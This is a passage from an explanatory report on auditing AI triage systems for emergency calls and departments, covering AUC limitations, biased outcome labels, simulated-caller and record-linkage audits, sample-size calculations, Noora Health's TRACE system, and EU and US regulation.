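Timing explains some of this. Doctors saw the score only after they had assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan, so it could affect care only if they changed their minds. The score was higher than they expected in about a quarter of cases, yet they almost never acted on it. The target may be an even bigger obstacle, because a patient with advanced cancer can have a high risk of dying within a month that no treatment in the emergency department will alter. A doctor who reads that score learns little about what to do next. ReachMD gives no results by sex or ethnicity. Less experienced doctors had less accurate intuition.

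Healio (2024) reports the same difficulty in an Australian trial, where AI support for diagnosing heart attacks did not improve patients' outcomes. But predictions can change care when they reach people who are free to act on them. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes real-time alerts about hospital patients who were getting worse. With the alerts, patients were 43% more likely to receive more intensive care and significantly less likely to die.

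### What a good average leaves out

Most research on these models reports only the AUC. Ashour and colleagues found 27 studies of triage technology, and the only randomised trial among them tested telephone triage, not AI. Four studies of AI in adult emergency departments had outcomes similar enough to pool, giving an AUC of 0.874 for critical care or deterioration. Conventional triage scored between 0.740 and 0.797 in the same studies.

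However, triage requires someone to choose a cut-off, not to rank random pairs of patients, and the AUC is the same whichever cut-off they choose. The next table shows what an AUC of 0.874 could mean for 10,000 visits, 500 of them by critically ill patients. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve of the same width in the critically ill and the other patients.

| Share of other patients correctly left below the cut-off | Critically ill patients missed | False alarms |
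|---|---|---|
| 90% | 184 | 950 |
| 80% | 109 | 1,900 |
| 70% | 68 | 2,850 |
| 60% | 43 | 3,800 |

The same model, with the same high AUC, can miss more than a third of critically ill patients or fewer than a tenth, depending on the cut-off. Few of the studies reported sensitivity and specificity at a stated cut-off, so Ashour and colleagues could not pool those figures. They project that AI could prevent 12 to 38 missed cases per 10,000 visits while adding 45 to 120 false alarms, but this depends on assumed cut-offs and rates of illness.

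The AUC can also hide a gap between groups, even when it is calculated separately by race or sex. Suppose the model in the table underrates everyone in one group by half a standard deviation, perhaps because their medical records are sparse. It would still rank patients within that group equally well, so the group's AUC would remain 0.874. But at the 80% cut-off, it would miss 39% of the group's critically ill patients, compared with 22% of those outside the group.

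Only one of the 14 prediction studies that the review assessed was at low risk of bias. The others were not, mainly because of how researchers had analysed and validated their models. The four pooled results also differed so much that Ashour and colleagues would expect the AUC in a new hospital to fall anywhere between 0.80 and 0.92.

### Whether outcomes correct nurses' bias

Dana Sax, who led the Californian audits, sees outcome prediction as a way to make triage fairer. In *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, a page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, Sax argues for models that predict critical illness or admission. The case for such models is strongest where nurses judge patients on little evidence and doctors later learn much more. For example, a nurse may doubt a patient's account of chest pain, but a blood test an hour later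 can show whether the heart is damaged.

The objection is that admission and intensive care are also decisions. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Clinical Outcomes for Children During Emergency Department Triage* acknowledges that departments may have different criteria for intensive care. Researchers can also choose what counts as an admission. In one check of its model, *The Sydney triage to admission risk tool with artificial intelligence* (2026) counted hospital stays of less than 24 hours as discharges. *Toward Child-Centred Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine* goes further and says that triage is not meant to predict outcomes.

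Developers can handle variation between hospitals by training a separate model for each one. A more serious problem arises when doctors misjudge the same patients as nurses do. At the children's hospital in Boston, the gap between Black and White children was in the same direction in admissions as in triage levels, so a model trained on admissions might learn much the same pattern from the doctors as it would have learned from the nurses.

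In heart attack records from Victoria, Australia, the gap between men and women over 50 was 14 points in the nurses' triage levels and 11 points in later moves to coronary care, intensive care or an operating theatre. As a rough estimate, training a tool on the later decisions instead of the triage levels would have removed only about a fifth of the gap. Some of the remaining gap may be justified, since not every heart attack needs such care.

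The two kinds of decision aren't independent either. A patient whom a nurse ranks as urgent sees a doctor and has tests sooner, and may be more likely to end up in intensive care as a result. The outcome therefore partly reflects the nurse's judgement.

Outcomes differ in how much they depend on clinicians' decisions. Admission depends on them most, and the Uppsala figures suggest that it has little to do with how quickly someone needs help. Intensive care depends on them less, though doctors may not offer it to frail patients. Cardiac arrest is close to a plain fact, but it is only one condition. Death is also a fact, but good care prevents some of the deaths that would be most useful for training a model.

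Vital signs may be the best compromise, because crews measure them in nearly everyone they reach, before anyone decides on hospital treatment. But they still miss pain, many strokes and some seriously ill older people. Selective labels are also a problem, because there are no vital signs for callers who neither got an ambulance nor came to hospital.

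## Applying the audit methods to AI triage

Hospital outcomes, expert opinion and test cases each miss some undertriage, so an audit of AI triage should combine them. This section uses the example of an invented phone line that takes 20,000 calls a month, 1,000 of them (5%) emergencies. Software talks to each caller, asks questions and recommends an ambulance, a same-day appointment with a doctor or self-care. One caller in ten has a foreign accent. Researchers have already used each of the methods below on nurses, dispatchers or software.

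### Simulated callers

The auditors write 60 cases in 30 pairs. As in the Dutch test of call handlers, one answer separates the harmless case in each pair from the urgent one. Each case has four versions, in which the caller is calm, distressed, accented or vague. The first three callers use the same words, so a consistent difference in the software's decisions between them must come from the voice. The vague caller opens with something like "I'm just not right" but gives the same facts when asked. With five runs of each version, the test takes 1,200 calls.

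This shows whether a caller's voice or opening words change the decision, and whether the software asks the decisive question. Vague callers are a particular worry. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models and found that they often gave non-urgent advice when they had too little information to decide. Some designs create a similar risk. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a nurse's notes and treats any symptom they don't mention as absent. That suits the complete notes used to test it, but on a phone line the system would treat a symptom as absent whenever nobody had asked about it.

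Simulated callers can't reveal a danger that nobody thought to script, or how many real callers resemble the actors.

Software is easier to test than a nurse, who might recognise a case the second time. But auditors must check that the software starts each call with no memory of earlier ones. In *SIM-UT* (2026), which tested chatbots with simulated users, one chatbot addressed a farmer as a new mother because it still had the previous case in memory. The researchers fixed this, but scores from before the fix are less reliable.

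Running each script repeatedly separates consistent errors from chance ones, but it doesn't add new emergencies. Ten scripts run 30 times each still test only ten emergencies.

The auditors also need to know which version of the software took each call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used the decision model Jev under the name "jev-latest", and its main runs didn't record which version answered. A separate check that day found only one version, but an audit lasting months may span several. The phone line should log the version with every call and repeat the 1,200 calls after each update.

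### Later ambulances, admissions and deaths

Record linkage covers real callers and can reveal errors that test scripts didn't anticipate. Auditors search for people whom the software sent to self-care or a same-day appointment but who soon called an ambulance, were admitted to hospital or died. They should report results for several follow-up periods, such as two hours, 24 hours and seven days.

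As with the Copenhagen helpline, this method will miss some seriously ill callers who never reach a hospital, and it will count some good advice as an error.

Auditors can replay the recording of a missed emergency through the current version of the AI to see whether it makes the same mistake. They should use the original audio, because a stored transcript would preserve the old version's transcription errors. Replay stops being exact once the new version asks a different question. If it asks about a head injury and the old one didn't, the recording contains no answer, and an actor has to finish the call using facts from the patient's records.

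Errors also cluster differently in AI triage. In England, the risk of undertriage varied greatly depending on which clinician answered the call. With AI triage, the same software assesses every caller, so a faulty update can affect all similar callers from the day it is released.

### A panel that cannot see the decision

Next, doctors rate a sample of recorded calls without knowing what the software decided. They can spot a dangerous decision that happened to end well, which linkage would miss. But if the software never asked about breathing, the doctors may not know that the caller was short of breath.

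Simulated patients avoid that problem. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (2026) tested a symptom tool from the health technology company Verily. Five physicians reviewed each case, reading the patient's full background as well as the conversation, so they could judge urgency using facts the tool had failed to draw out. The researchers treated the most common rating as the correct answer and generally settled ties in favor of the more urgent level.

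The researchers fixed the tool's version and the pass marks in advance. They set a 5% limit for undertriage of urgent cases, based partly on trauma guidance, because no authoritative figure exists for adults seeking advice remotely. The tool could pass only if the whole confidence interval lay below 5%, which meant undertriaging at most 11 of the 406 urgent cases (2.7%). It undertriaged 28 (6.9%) and failed.

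Only three of the 28 errors were among the 312 urgent cases on which all five physicians agreed (1.0%). The other 25 were among the remaining 94 cases (27%). Some of those 25 may have been reasonable decisions, but an audit that kept only clear-cut emergencies would have made the tool look safer, with an error rate about one-seventh of the rate across all 406 cases.

Real calls are harder to sample because missed emergencies are rare among them. Suppose the software sends ambulances to 3,000 callers a month and misses 60 of the 1,000 emergencies. Those 60 would be among the 17,000 other calls, so a random sample of 500 would contain about two of them. Five doctors spending five minutes each on every call would need more than 200 hours in total to review that sample. It would be better to give the panel the calls that linkage flagged, mixed with ordinary ones so that the doctors can't tell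 which ended badly. The panel can also review a smaller random sample to look for kinds of error that linkage doesn't catch.

Language models would be cheaper judges, but they aren't yet a safe substitute. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a clinician to review 16 chatbot answers without seeing the AI judges' verdicts. In one case, both AI judges classified the answer as advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. The clinician thought the answer made the urgency depend on further conditions when it should have recommended urgent care. An AI judge can also give different verdicts on the same item. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a language model judged 82 items twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71.

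### Matched calls near the cut-off

The auditors can also match callers with and without an accent who reported the same symptoms, age and medical history. Most pairs will get the same decision even if the software is faulty, because most cases are clearly urgent, such as an unconscious patient, or clearly minor, such as a splinter. Differences are more likely near the cut-off between two urgency levels.

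Many triage models produce a numerical score, which makes these calls easy to find. Suppose the software sends an ambulance at a score of 0.5 or more, and that among callers who score between 0.4 and 0.5, 12% of those with an accent turn out to have an emergency, compared with 6% of the others. The software is then underrating accented callers, much as the cost-based health score underrated Black patients. The auditors should compare callers on the same side of the cut-off, because sending an ambulance can change the outcome.

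This comparison misses the worst misjudgements because their scores are far from the cut-off. For example, a calm man having a heart attack might score 0.05. Matched callers may also differ in ways that the software did not record.

Random variation matters most near the cut-off. When Jev judged the same items five times, about 3% of its verdicts on one set of exam answers changed at least once, and all the changes were on items with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The auditors should therefore run each matched call several times. They can also have another speaker re-record the caller's part and play it to the software, which removes any hidden medical difference between two callers. They can test wording in the same way. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that even strong models change their recommendations when clinically irrelevant details of a patient's text change.

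### How many emergencies are enough

If the software handles 300 different emergencies without missing one, its true miss rate could still be about 1%, because software with that rate would miss none of 300 emergencies about 5% of the time (0.99^300). As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the miss rate after no misses is three divided by the number of emergencies.

Comparing two groups takes more. The number of emergencies needed in each group, n, is approximately:

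n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The 1.96 limits to 5% the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For miss rates of 4% and 8%, the formula gives about 550.

| Miss rates in the two groups | Emergencies per group | Calls per group if 5% are emergencies |
|---|---|---|
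| 20% and 30% | 290 | 5,800 |
| 4% and 8% | 550 | 11,000 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 22,800 |
| 4% and 6% | 1,860 | 37,200 |

Detecting the same doubling of risk therefore requires a larger audit when the software is safer. On the imagined line, accented callers have 100 emergencies a month, so collecting 550 would take five and a half months. Using every emergency among the other callers would reduce the number needed from accented callers to about 380, but collecting those would still take nearly four months. If linkage finds only half of the emergencies, collection would take twice as long.

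A developer may well update the software several times in that period. Pooling data from different versions could hide a fault that one update introduced and another removed. Simulated calls can provide a quick check after every update, while linkage slowly builds evidence about real callers.

### A reference standard with different blind spots

In the earlier example, a distress detector appeared to miss nobody because the nurses who set the standard also listened for distress. The same thing could happen here. Doctors who listen to the recordings may be swayed by the voice, as French emergency physicians were by a deeper voice, while those who read the software's transcript will share its transcription errors.

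Some panel members should read a human-made transcript, while others listen to the call, because any breathing they can hear is useful evidence. The auditors should also use evidence that neither the software nor the panel had, such as an oxygen reading the ambulance crew took later.

The standard used to judge a triage system can share the system's rules as well as its inputs. Janiszewski and colleagues built a system in which a language model answers the questions in a set of nursing guidelines and a fixed rule then picks the level of care. It chose correctly in 95% of 566 cases, compared with 47% for the language model alone. But the organisation that wrote the guidelines also wrote the cases, each to test one question in the guidelines. The 95% therefore shows that the system follows the guidelines well. If the guidelines omit a kind of heart attack, the system and the answer key will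 both miss it, and the score won't reveal the error.

### Sensitivity by group and by presentation

Reporting sensitivity by group can reveal a gap but may not show how to fix it. In this invented example, each group has 500 emergencies.

| Emergencies caught | Clear description | Vague description | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 380 of 400 (95%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 425 of 500 (85%) |
| Group B | 190 of 200 (95%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 325 of 500 (65%) |

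The software's detection rate for emergencies is 20 percentage points lower in group B, but only because more people in that group describe their symptoms vaguely. Better follow-up questions would help both groups. If the gap remained among people who gave equally clear descriptions, the auditors should check speech recognition or what the model learned from past decisions. They should also report false alarms for each cell.

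### A readable rule in India

Some designs make the cause of an error easier to find. Noora Health, a non-profit in India, answers more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborns. Its first AI system gave a language model a list of danger signs and asked whether each message was an emergency. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, TRACE, which separates interpreting the message from judging its urgency.

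A language model first translates the message into English. It then picks out symptoms from a list of 184, along with details such as the stage of pregnancy. Clinicians supplied 745 everyday phrases to help it, including "bachcha move nahi kar raha" (the baby isn't moving). Finally, a program rather than the language model makes the final decision, using 231 rules that the clinicians wrote. For example, a baby moving less is an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first.

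The researchers tested four designs on 427 messages, which two clinicians had labelled independently. The last two columns are calculated from the study's results.

| | Sensitivity | Emergencies missed (of 147) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a list of danger signs | 56.5% | 64 | 44 |
| Language model with the clinicians' rules | 83.7% | 24 | 87 |
| TRACE, picking out symptoms but no other details | 81.0% | 28 | 71 |
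| Full TRACE | 81.0% | 28 | 73 |

Writing down the clinicians' rules produced most of the improvement, and a language model simply given those rules did about as well as TRACE at two-thirds of the cost. TRACE's advantage is that staff can trace each mistake. In one case, it detected severe high blood pressure in a pregnant woman but raised no alarm, because the rule covered only women enrolled in the high-risk pregnancy programme. Clinicians can widen such a rule without changing the language model.

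Readable rules don't remove every proxy. An auditor can confirm that no rule mentions distress or spelling, but either could still affect which symptoms the model extracts. Counterfactual tests should therefore compare the extracted symptoms as well as the final decisions. Unlike Noora's nurses, TRACE also can't ask follow-up questions.

Jagga and colleagues report sensitivity by language, which few developers do. It ranged from 73% in Punjabi to 87% in Telugu. But the test included only 11 Punjabi emergencies, and the confidence interval for that language, 45% to 100%, is too wide to show whether Punjabi speakers get worse triage.

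TRACE went into service in June 2026 and has since flagged 28,535 of 152,421 messages as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms and did not report more missed emergencies than before. Their reports are weaker evidence than the test, in which 38% of TRACE's flags were false alarms by the clinicians' labels. The rate may have fallen because the test contained harder messages or because clinicians have since added 48 rules, but busy nurses may also leave some false alarms unmarked. If so, they may overlook missed emergencies too. Noora plans to check the nurses' corrections, and a randomised trial of its whole chatbot service will look at patients' outcomes.

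### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if it evaluates emergency calls, sets priorities for ambulances or triages emergency patients. Developers of high-risk software must show that their systems are accurate and must assess the risks to health and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also treat software that only alerts staff to a life-threatening call in the queue as high-risk. Having a person make the final decision doesn't change the classification. Splitting the software into parts doesn't change it either, so a European system built like TRACE would count as one system.

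Software that only transcribes emergency calls is outside this category, although poor transcription of some accents could cause undertriage. A transcription tool that feeds triage software would presumably be included. It is less clear whether the imagined phone line would be. Under the draft's suggested definition, taken from telecoms law, an emergency call is a request for emergency help made to an official answering centre. A call to a general advice line might not meet that definition, but the line could still count as a patient triage system or a medical device.

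The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these obligations. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk because it is, or is part of, a regulated product such as a medical device. The act covers systems already in service by then only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Developers also lack most of the technical standards that would help them prove compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

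In 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from medical device rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of that exemption in January 2026 (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). The agency still regulates software for time-critical decisions, but Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) notes that it hasn't clarified which decisions are time-critical. The guidance concerns tools for health professionals. The CITI Program, a compliance training provider, says device rules generally cover decision support for patients and caregivers. Software that decides over the phone whether a patient needs an ambulance would therefore probably count as a medical device.

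### Cost, privacy and live services

Most of the work in an audit falls to clinicians, since running 1,200 simulated calls through software takes little effort. Noora's dataset contains only 769 messages because its clinicians had no time to label more. Health services could share the work by using the same scripts, but they should keep some scripts secret so that developers can't tune their software to the test.

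Privacy is a stronger objection to linkage than to simulated calls, which need no patient data. Noora's agreements with government partners forbid it to send patient data to commercial labelling companies. Yet nobody can calculate miss rates by language or ethnicity without data on them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets out when EU law allows companies and health services to use such data to look for bias. They must first show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must also restrict access, delete the data afterwards and keep it from other parties. That last condition could make it hard to use outside auditors, who might have to write the analysis, let the health service run it and receive only the totals.

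Testing can also interfere with real patients' care. Putting all 1,200 simulated calls through the live line would add 6% to a month's calls, and some could send out a real ambulance. The auditors should run most of them on a copy of the software. A copy won't reproduce bad connections or handovers to staff, so a few dozen calls should go through the live line at quiet times, with someone ready to cancel any ambulance that is sent.

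The service shouldn't wait for the whole audit before acting. If simulated callers who have an accent and report chest pain repeatedly get advice to stay at home, the service can start sending such calls to a nurse the same day, months before linkage could confirm the problem in real patients.
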